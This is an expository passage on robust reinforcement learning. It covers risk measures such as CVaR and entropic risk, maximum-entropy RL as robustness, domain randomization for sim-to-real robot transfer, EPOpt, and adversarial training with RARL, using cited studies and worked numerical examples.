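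The penalty form guarantees that, for model errors of every size, the expected return under $P$ is at least $\text{ERM}_\lambda(X)-\text{KL}(P,\hat P)/\lambda$. If the true success probability is 0.7, the divergence is 0.154 and the guarantee at $\lambda=0.2$ is 6.76, while the actual expected return is 7. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit of $-\ln\alpha$ on the divergence gives a related measure, entropic value at risk.

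Unlike CVaR, entropic risk depends on the units of reward. If every reward doubles and $\lambda$ stays at 0.1, the risky action is worth 15.06 and the safe one 16, so the agent switches to the safe action. A value of $\lambda$ tuned on one task is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the agent will be on another.

### Time consistency

An objective is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start remains best when the agent later applies the same objective to the rest of the episode. CVaR is not time-consistent. Let $\alpha$ again be one third, and suppose the agent receives 9.5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise faces the risky-or-safe choice.

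- If the agent plans to play safe, the worst third of outcomes are all 8, so the CVaR is 8.
- If it plans to take the risk, 4% of episodes end in failure. The rest of the worst third are 9.5s, and the CVaR is 8.36.

The risky plan is better at the start. But an agent that reaches the choice and considers the worst third of the remaining outcomes values the risky action at 7 and the safe one at 8, so it abandons its plan.

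To carry out the original plan, the agent must remember something about the past. It can track the reward collected so far. With the threshold $z$ in the first CVaR formula held fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose state includes this running total. But the total is continuous and has no natural bounds, which makes planning slow. Chow and colleagues instead tracked a risk level between 0 and 1. It starts at $\alpha$, and after each transition the agent multiplies it by the factor $\xi$ that the adversary applied to that transition. They wrote a Bellman equation for the enlarged state and solved it by value iteration, interpolating between a finite number of risk levels.

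Many later algorithms adopted this equation, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. The equation correctly evaluates a fixed policy and fails only when used to choose one. It fails because it lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has divided the probability between branches, whereas the adversary should respond to the agent's policy.

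The example above shows the error. Against the safe plan, the adversary puts all the probability on the branch with the choice, which gives a return of 8. Against the risky plan, it triples only the probability of failure, which gives 8.36. If the agent can respond to how the adversary divides the probability between the branches, neither attack works as well. The adversary's best division is then 60% on the branch with the choice and 40% on the branch with a certain return of 9.5. The risk level at the choice is then one half, where both actions are worth 8, so the equation returns 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 8.6, a value that no policy achieves.

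Godbout and Durand prove that the equation's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error is an overestimate. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on state and risk level is optimal for every starting $\alpha$. Chow and colleagues had presented solving for all risk levels at once as an advantage of their method. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Neither paper undermines the equivalence between CVaR and a shared budget of model errors, which concerns a fixed policy.

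Nested CVaR is time-consistent, but its value depends on when the agent learns the results. Ten risks are worth 70 if the results arrive one by one and 79.5 if they all arrive at the end, although the total has the same distribution in both cases. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions, the only measures that are time-consistent and don't depend on when the results arrive are entropic risk and its two limits, the expectation and the worst outcome. Under entropic risk with $\lambda=0.2$, the ten risks are worth 75.3 either way.

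Discounting complicates even this case because it multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect on the agent's choice as multiplying $\lambda$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.2$, an agent that faces the same choice at every step chooses the safe option the first three times and the risky one from then on.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward:

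$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P,r)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right],\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm of this kind.

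Researchers often justify the entropy bonus as an aid to exploration. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) showed that maximizing reward with the bonus also solves a game against an adversary that chooses the reward function. The intuition comes from rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can easily beat a player who always chooses rock. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) described which reward changes the bonus protects against and added a result for dynamics. Both results set $\kappa=1$.

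For rewards, the adversary may substitute any function $\tilde r$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t\ln\sum_a\exp\big(r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)\big)\right]\le\epsilon.$$

A policy's worst-case return over this set is exactly $J_{\text{MaxEnt}}-\epsilon$, so the same policy maximizes both. One of the paper's examples has a single state and two actions with rewards 2 and 1. Let $\epsilon=\ln 2$, the smallest value at which the set contains the original rewards. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 2, but the adversary can reduce this to about 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes action 1 with probability 0.73 and earns 1.73 on average, and the adversary's best response to it makes both actions worth 1.62. Compared with always taking action 1, randomizing lowers the return by 0.27 under the original rewards but raises the worst-case return by 0.31.

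For dynamics, the result is only a lower bound, and it requires training on a different reward. If the designer wants a high return under a positive reward $r$, the agent must train on the pessimistic reward

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\ln r(s,a)+\mathcal H(P(\cdot|s,a)).$$

The logarithm makes very low rewards costly, and the entropy term favors situations in which the next state is already hard to predict. The adversary may choose any transition model $\tilde P$ for which the expected sum over time of $\ln\sum_{a,s'}P(s'|s_t,a)/\tilde P(s'|s_t,a)$ is at most $\epsilon$. It can thus make a large change in a few states or small changes in many. The bound is

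$$\min_{\tilde P}J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\tilde P,r)\ \ge\ \exp\left(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P,\bar r)+\ln T-\epsilon\right).$$

The published statements of both results omit the $-\epsilon$, and without it the dynamics bound is false. A counterexample is a deterministic task that gives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps regardless of the actions taken, with a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability. The left side is 10 plus 6.9 of entropy, while the right side without $\epsilon$ is 10,240. Including the term does not change which policy maximizes the bound for a given $\epsilon$, but it makes the guaranteed return much lower.

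With a finite list of actions, $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, so a larger $\kappa$ protects against larger changes. But the bound implies little about an ordinary SAC run, because it uses the task's own reward instead of $\bar r$. If the noise in the dynamics is the same everywhere, the guarantee for such a run applies to an exponential of the training reward. Also, a policy that maximizes a lower bound might not have the best worst-case performance.

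The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine mostly compared SAC with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy:

- In a task of pushing a puck to a goal, they added an obstacle after training. TD3 had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while SAC had learned many routes and often went around it.
- When they moved the puck in the middle of an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger shifts. All the agents did well without a disturbance.
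- In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time with small displacements, only SAC succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither did beyond that.
- On locomotion tasks with changed body masses, a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as two methods by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor that train against altered actions.

The comparison of entropy coefficients is the most informative, since SAC and TD3 differ in more than the entropy bonus. In another test, maximum-entropy agents did best against adversarial rewards on four control tasks. This is unsurprising, because the worst-case reward was $r-\ln\pi(a|s)$, and these agents are trained to maximize its expected sum.

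All these guarantees assume that the agent keeps acting randomly after training. The 2019 paper notes that many evaluations of maximum-entropy agents replace the random policy with a deterministic one, to which the guarantees do not apply.

### Choosing the uncertainty set first

Maximum-entropy methods start with a penalty or bonus, which implies an uncertainty set. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) instead starts with a set chosen by the designer and derives the penalty that makes ordinary planning give the robust answer.

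Suppose that only the rewards are uncertain, and that the reward errors in state $s$ can be any vector of length at most $\rho_r$. The worst-case value then satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with a penalty of $\rho_r\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ subtracted, where the norm $\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared action probabilities. This penalty depends only on the policy. The norm is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.5 for one that chooses equally among four actions, so the penalty favors randomness, as an entropy bonus does.

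Entropy regularization can also be expressed as robustness to reward errors. A bonus equal to the policy's entropy corresponds to a set of errors in which the adversary must add at least $\ln(1/\pi(a|s))$ to the reward for each action. This amount is never negative, so the adversary cannot lower any reward. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of actions from each reward leaves the best policy unchanged and gives a more natural set, in which the adversary may lower the reward of any action that the policy chooses more often than uniform random choice would. The set still depends on the policy, so different policies face different adversaries.

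Uncertain transitions add a second penalty. If $\rho_P$ limits the length of the transition errors in each state, the total is

$$\lVert\pi_s\rVert\left(\rho_r+\gamma\rho_P\lVert v\rVert\right),$$

where $v$ is the vector of all state values. A transition error costs more when the futures it can take away are worth more, which a penalty on the policy alone cannot express. Derman and colleagues call the resulting problem a twice-regularized, or R², MDP.

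The formula is quick to compute. On a grid of 25 cells, evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds with no robustness, 0.02 seconds with the R² penalty and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that calls an optimization solver at each step. Much of this gap comes from the solver, which the penalties of Kumar and colleagues in the previous section also avoid.

The simplicity comes from letting the adversary alter transition probabilities without keeping their sum at 1. The penalty therefore depends on the size of the values, not the differences between them. If two next states are worth 10 and 0, $\lVert v\rVert$ is 10. If both values rise by 100, the norm rises to about 149, although the agent has no more to lose from confusing the two states. Kumar and colleagues' penalty for the L1 norm uses the difference, which is 10 in both cases.

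The convergence proof also restricts $\rho_P$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho_P$ must be below about 0.022 for 25 states and 0.0011 for 10,000. It also cannot exceed the smallest nominal transition probability, which is zero whenever some transition is impossible, as in a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to learning from experience. They trained an R² version of DQN on three small control tasks (Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar), with five random seeds each, then tested it with altered physical properties such as gravity. It did about as well as a robust DQN, and both usually did better than ordinary DQN. An R² update took about 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 for robust DQN and 0.25 for ordinary DQN.

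The worst-case objective may not have caused these gains. This version uses a state-action-rectangular set with the same radius everywhere, so it subtracts the same amount from the target for every action. In the three tasks, the best policy either reaches a goal as soon as possible or keeps a pole up as long as possible, and a small, equal penalty at each step doesn't change either aim. The improvement probably came from the penalty's effect on how the network learned.

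### What the implied sets leave out

With CVaR, entropic risk or an entropy bonus, the designer controls the size of the uncertainty set but not its shape. A robot's builder may know that the load can vary by 5 kg while gravity stays fixed, but cannot specify this through $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or $\kappa$. CVaR and entropic risk also depend on randomness in the nominal model. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy has only one possible return. Its CVaR equals that return at every level, so the agent gains no protection against a heavier load. One remedy is to randomize the simulator, as EPOpt does by training on the worst fraction of randomly drawn simulators.

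None of these results covers an adversary that falsifies observations in response to the policy. Such an adversary makes the agent act in state $s$ as it would in another state $\hat s$. If the policy is deterministic, the resulting trajectory may have zero nominal probability, and no reweighting can make it possible. If the policy is random, the trajectory is possible, but the change in its probability may far exceed the budget. For example, if an agent picks a harmful action with probability 0.1 in the true state and 0.9 in the reported one, one false observation multiplies the probability of that action by 9, and ten in a row multiply the probability of ten harmful actions by about 3.5 billion.

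An entropy bonus does not prevent this, because it rewards randomness within each state but does not limit how sharply the policy changes between neighboring states. SAC's bonus did not protect the undefended Ant agent described in the first section, whose return turned negative under a learned observation attack.

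## Training across randomized simulators

A robot's builder who expects loads of up to 5 kg can put this knowledge directly into the simulator. In domain randomization, the designer chooses a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over simulator parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction, damping and delays. The agent then maximizes its average return over simulators drawn from this distribution:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

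Here $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a value for each parameter.
2. Run an episode in a simulator with those values.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, which tries to raise the average return over all the episodes.

Most designers keep the randomized values fixed during an episode. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) explains why changing them at every step is awkward. If the simulator resizes the cubes in a stack at each step, the cubes drift apart or overlap, which creates motion that no real stack would show.

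The review traces the approach to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues trained robot controllers in a simulator with random noise on the sensors and motors. Jakobi later argued that a controller that works reliably under such noise will also work in reality, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. Experiments with legged robots have since contradicted this.

### From random textures to random physics

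Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network only on crude computer renderings to locate objects on a table from a single camera picture. Each rendering had random colors, patterns and lights, a slightly different camera position, and up to ten distracting objects. On 480 real webcam pictures, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. A robot arm that used the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

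Variety in the renderings was essential. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Removing distracting objects from the training scenes raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. However, the network only located objects, and standard planning software moved the arm.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) randomized the simulator's physics while training an agent to control a robot arm and push a puck to a target on a table. The researchers randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times the default) and the damping of each joint (from 0.2 to 20 times). They also varied the time between actions and added sensor noise at every step. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the two moved quite differently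 in response to the same commands.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the puck ended at the target. The simulated tests used random physics for every policy. The last policy uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a learned summary of the episode so far.

| Training | Policy's memory | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
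| One simulator | none | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomized | none | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomized | last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized | LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomization clearly helped, since 8 successes in 12 attempts with it and 0 in 10 without it is very unlikely to be luck. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because if the LSTM and memoryless policies were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in six.

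Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies with one source of variation removed from each. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed time between actions and to 25% without sensor noise. It fell to 48% with the puck's friction fixed and to 64% with the arm's masses fixed. For this task, varying the timing and adding sensor noise seem to have mattered more than varying friction or mass.

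### Why memory matters

A policy that sees only the current state cannot tell a heavy puck from a light one at rest, so it has to use the same push for both. A policy with memory can push, observe how far the puck moves, and adjust.

In the three-state example with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, remembering the first attempt raises the worst-case return from 2.37 to 4.29. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it raises the average return by the same amount.

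The simulator's parameters are known during training, so Peng and colleagues gave them to the network that estimates returns, which the robot does not need after training. The policy itself had to infer the parameters from the motion.

Robot designers have since developed this kind of adaptation further. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, describe several examples:

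- In 2020, Lee and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that could see the true terrain. They then trained a "student" to imitate it using only the recent history of the robot's own joint and body sensors. The student walked over varied real terrain on the four-legged robot ANYmal.
- Rapid motor adaptation (2021) trains a separate network to estimate a summary of the current physical conditions from recent history. A real four-legged robot adapted within a fraction of a second.
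- In 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on histories of observations and actions. It walked a humanoid robot outdoors and handled disturbances without any change to its weights.

### How close randomization comes to the optimum

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) analyzes how much return an agent loses by training for average return across simulators instead of training on the real dynamics. The analysis assumes that, among policies with memory, training finds the one with the highest average return. The "sim-to-real gap" is how far this policy's return in the real world falls below the best possible return there.

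Suppose the simulator has $M$ equally likely settings and an episode lasts $H$ steps. The bound needs two conditions. One of the settings must match reality exactly, and in every setting the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. The gap is then at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}.$$

The largest possible gap grows in proportion to $H$, so under these conditions the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. If every pair of settings also differs by at least a fixed amount in the outcome of some action, the agent can identify the real setting quickly, and the gap grows only as $\log^3 H$. Without this separation, no policy can guarantee a gap below the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

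The proof starts from a policy designed to learn which setting it is in and then exploit what it has learned. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ settings. The policy trained across all the settings has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. But all of its loss could fall on the real setting, so the proof only guarantees that its real-world loss is at most $MC$.

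With continuous parameters, the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality replaces $1/M$, if the policy's return changes smoothly near the real parameters. If only 1% of draws resemble the real robot, the bound is about 100 times $C$. A policy can therefore perform poorly on an unusual robot even if its average performance is excellent.

The condition on $D$ excludes irreversible mistakes, such as a fall from which the robot cannot get up. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. The bound is also very loose. With $D=10$ and $M=100$, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is smaller than $H$ only for episodes longer than about 2.6 billion steps, whereas Peng and colleagues trained with episodes of 100 steps. The theory helps explain why randomization and memory work well together, but it cannot predict how a particular robot will perform.

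### A good average can hide a failing corner

Suppose a designer randomizes a robot's load and the floor's friction independently. A fast gait earns 3,000 unless the load is in the heaviest fifth of its range and the friction is in the lowest fifth, in which case the robot falls and earns 300. A slow gait earns 2,800 everywhere.

The robot is heavily loaded on a slippery floor in 4% of the draws, and the fast gait fails in all of them. Its average return is still 0.96 × 3,000 + 0.04 × 300 = 2,892, so domain randomization selects it over the slow gait. Over the worst 10% of draws, however, the fast gait averages only 1,920, while the slow gait still earns 2,800.

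*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) applies the conditional value at risk from the previous section to randomized simulators. It draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns. Training on these episodes alone from the start was unstable because the agent had few good episodes to learn from, so the first 100 updates used all the episodes and the next 100 used only the worst.

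They tested the method on the simulated one-legged Hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table summarizes returns over a grid of these parameters.

| Training episodes used | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Randomized, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
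| Randomized, worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Randomized, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Randomized, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes instead of all of them lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rose much less, so the failing region shrank but did not disappear. Training on the worst half brought no benefit.

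The agents also coped with some variation that they had not trained on. When every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, the agent trained on the worst 10% still hopped well over a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when mass also varied in training. All these tests were in simulation.

By the dual formula for conditional value at risk, training on the worst 10% protects against changes to the distribution that make each simulator at most ten times as likely. Training can therefore still miss failures in a rare corner of the parameter space. If the fast gait failed only when five independent parameters were all in their worst fifth, that corner would contain 0.032% of the draws, and only about 7% of batches of 240 would include one. The fast gait would average 2,991 over its worst 10%, so lower-tail training would choose it too.

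### Choosing the ranges

A range of simulators that is too narrow can leave out the real robot's conditions, and one that is too wide can make the agent's behavior overly cautious. Suppose a robot without memory chooses a single walking speed. Its reward equals that speed if the floor has enough grip to support it, and zero if the robot slips. The real floor supports speeds up to 2.0. The table gives the speed with the highest average reward for three ranges of grip, with every value in a range equally likely.

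| Range of grip in training | Speed chosen | Reward on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 to 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A policy with memory could start slowly and speed up until its feet began to slip, so training across a wide range of friction would reduce its performance less.

Wide ranges also make learning harder. Muratore and colleagues warn that training fails if the noise is too strong, and that the computation needed to evaluate a policy over all combinations of parameter values grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) add in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* that varying irrelevant factors can reduce performance on the real robot. They also found that visual changes need not look realistic, as long as they vary what varies in reality and leave the task unchanged.

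OpenAI automated the choice of ranges for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. As Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe, automatic domain randomization starts with a single simulator based on measurements of the real hand. It then widens each parameter's range as the agent improves:

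1. Set one parameter to the upper or lower limit of its range, and draw the others at random.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough runs at that limit, move the limit outward if the average is above a high threshold, and inward if it is below a low one.

The policy used an LSTM. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that once the simulators become too varied for the network to memorize a solution for each, it has to learn to adapt. They report clear signs of adaptation in tests of the trained policy. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

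This procedure can also miss a combination of extreme parameter values at which the policy fails, because each test averages over the other parameters. In the example with two gaits, setting the load to its maximum and drawing the friction at random gives the fast gait an average of 0.8 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 300 = 2,460. If the threshold were 2,400, the procedure would widen the range of loads even though the robot already falls whenever it carries a heavy load on a slippery floor.

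Another approach is to tune the ranges with data from the target robot. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, treat this as two nested optimization problems. The inner problem trains a policy on a given distribution of simulator parameters, and the outer searches for the distribution whose policy performs best on the target. Tuning the distribution raised returns by an average of 102% on Hopper and 80% on Walker. However, the target was a second simulator, and the initial distribution was a weak baseline because it gave every parameter the same variance regardless of its units.

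He and Xu describe two methods that use real robots to choose the distribution of simulator parameters. SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated motions match recorded ones, so it doesn't need to measure reward on the robot. BayRn searches for the distribution that gives the highest return on the real robot. A third system, DrEureka, uses a language model to write both the reward function and the randomization ranges. Its designs matched those of human experts, and one of them trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. He and Xu consider it an open question whether language models should make such choices when safety depends on them.

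### Errors that no range contains

Randomizing the parameters of an equation does not help if the equation itself is wrong. For example, an electric motor loses torque as it spins faster. If a simulator gives the motor a constant torque limit, no value of that limit will reproduce this loss. The real world is then outside the set of simulators, so the bounds from Chen and colleagues do not apply.

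Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, used simulation to train Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to run. With the original simulator, training produced no agile gait, and the real robot fell over immediately. The simulator's motor model seemed to damp motion too strongly, and the simulator had no delay between sensing and acting. After the researchers improved the motor model and added a delay, training produced a gallop that reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the real robot. He and Xu conclude from this work that the simulator needed a better motor model before randomizing the dynamics could cover the remaining uncertainty.

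Peng and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded with a poorly calibrated simulator. Pushing a puck is probably more forgiving, because the arm can correct a bad push with another one, whereas a galloping robot falls if its motors behave differently than in simulation. Even for the Rubik's Cube hand, which trained with very wide randomization ranges, Akkaya and colleagues found that a more accurate model of the finger joints significantly improved performance.

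Soft materials are even harder to simulate. He and Xu's survey cites a 2018 experiment in which Matas and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to handle cloth, randomizing both the images and the physics. The real arm succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging. Across the survey's cloth and rope studies, stronger randomization helped less than changing what the robot learned in simulation, for example teaching it to recognize matching points on the fabric instead of teaching it a complete policy.

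### Practice and evidence in 2025 and 2026

Robot designers now often combine a simulator fitted to real measurements, randomization of what remains uncertain, and a policy that adapts from history. ASAP (2025) uses recordings of a real humanoid to learn a correction to the simulator's response to each action, then continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. RAPTOR (2026) trains many teacher policies, distills them into one adaptive student, and tests it on physically different quadrotor drones. Researchers also continue to work on motor models, as in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026).

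He and Xu graded how well the experiments support one main claim from each of 185 papers. Of the 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality, 34 (79%) rest on a comparison in which only the transferred component differed. Only 3 (7%) also come with the number of runs and a measure of how much the results varied. The papers were hand-picked and graded mainly by one person, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field.

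The survey found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. A replication counted only if a group with no author in common with the original paper repeated the same comparison under similar conditions. Success with a new robot or a new task did not qualify. Many laboratories have trained robots in randomized simulators and then run them in the real world, so there is little doubt that the approach can work. It is much less certain how much of the success comes from randomization and how much from better simulators or memory.

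### Random draws and deliberate attacks

Domain randomization prepares an agent for disturbances that are common in its training distribution, but an adversary can search for rare ones. Suppose that during training, the simulator pushes a robot left or right at random at each step. Twenty pushes in a row to the left, starting at a given step, have a probability of about one in a million, but an adversary that chooses the direction can apply them in every episode. Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the simulated hand with randomly generated networks rather than a trained adversary, so nothing in their training searched for the agent's weaknesses.

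Training with random sensor noise has the same limitation, since errors chosen by an adversary do much more damage than random errors of the same size.

Memory may not help either if an adversary can change the dynamics during an episode. A policy that adapts from history uses the recent past to predict how the robot will respond next. An adversary could let the policy adapt to a floor with good grip and then make the floor slippery just as the robot starts to turn. The bounds of Chen and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that the dynamics stay fixed throughout an episode.

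## Training against an opponent that applies forces

An opponent that learns can find harmful sequences of pushes that random draws almost never produce. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, now known as RARL, that trains an agent together with such an opponent. The opponent applies forces to the robot's body, because many simulator errors have the same effect as an extra force.

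### Model error as a disturbance

Suppose a simulated robot weighs 10 kg and the real one 12 kg. A push of 60 N accelerates the real robot at 5 m/s². The same push would accelerate the simulated robot equally fast if a force of 10 N opposed it. Practice against opposing forces therefore prepares the agent for a heavier body, even if the designer never thought of varying the weight. Pinto and colleagues give the example of high friction, which resembles a force applied at the point of contact, opposite to the direction of motion.

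This idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that limits how strongly disturbances affect a machine. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give its central quantity, the worst ratio of error to disturbance under a controller $\pi$:

$$\lVert T_\pi\rVert_\infty^2=\sup_{w\ne 0}\frac{\sum_k\lVert y_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$ and $y_k$ is the error, such as a pole's distance from upright. If $\lVert T_\pi\rVert_\infty=3$, no disturbance can cause errors more than three times its size, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. Engineers look for controllers with a small ratio of error to disturbance by solving a game in which an adversary chooses the disturbance and is penalized for its size. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this game to reinforcement learning in 2005, and RARL extended it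 to deep neural networks. RARL caps the force instead of penalizing it, and does not guarantee a bound on the ratio.

### The game and its training

At each step, the agent and the opponent both observe the state. The agent then chooses its torques $a^1$ while the opponent chooses its forces $a^2$. The opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's, so their policies $\mu$ and $\nu$ play a zero-sum game:

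$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

The opponent chooses separately in each state, which makes this a robust MDP with a state-rectangular uncertainty set. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give both policies random starting weights.
2. Hold the opponent fixed and update the agent for several iterations. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO.
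3. Hold the agent fixed and update the opponent in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The designer decides where the forces act and how strong they can be. The table lists these locations and the return without disturbances of the best of 50 agents trained by each method.

| Task | Where the opponent pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | center of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
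| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best agent scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, and about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The average score over all 50 agents was higher with RARL on all four tasks. This is surprising because the agents trained under harder conditions than they were tested in. A later comparison did not reproduce the gain. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of forces and reported normalized undisturbed returns of 0.79 with RARL and 0.78 without on Hopper, 0.72 and 0.77 on HalfCheetah, and 0.84 and 0.85 on Walker2d.

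To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained agents with one torso mass (6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d) and one friction coefficient, then varied both. In their graphs, the return fell less with RARL as mass or friction moved away from the training value, and RARL did better at most combinations of the two on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

The learned forces also made physical sense. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the opponent lifted it slightly, which reduced its grip much as a slippery floor would. While the foot was in the air, the opponent pushed it horizontally to slow the robot down.

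### Why training can fail

Learning to knock a robot over is easier than learning to keep it upright. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, warn that a strong opponent can therefore destabilize training and even leave the agent less robust. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, sampled 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker under RARL. In many of those steps, the walker was close to the ground and barely moving, so it got little practice at walking.

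The game is also hard to solve. When the agent and opponent are neural networks, the return is not concave in the agent's weights or convex in the opponent's, so gradient steps can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. The result can also depend on whether the agent or the opponent moves first.

Alternating updates can fail even without neural networks. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. In one of their examples, the state is a single number:

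$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2$$

The agent minimizes the total cost and the opponent maximizes it. The last term penalizes the opponent's disturbance. With the agent's control $u=-Kx$ and the opponent's disturbance $w=-Lx$, each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The state shrinks to zero if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if the multiplier is below −1 or above 1.

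Suppose the agent begins training with $K=-4.6$. Without an opponent, the multiplier is 0.63 and the system is stable. From a starting state of 1, the total cost is 37 when $L=0$ and 103 when $L=2$, and it grows without bound as $L$ approaches 2.47, where the multiplier reaches 1. An opponent that trains against this controller keeps increasing $L$ until the system becomes unstable.

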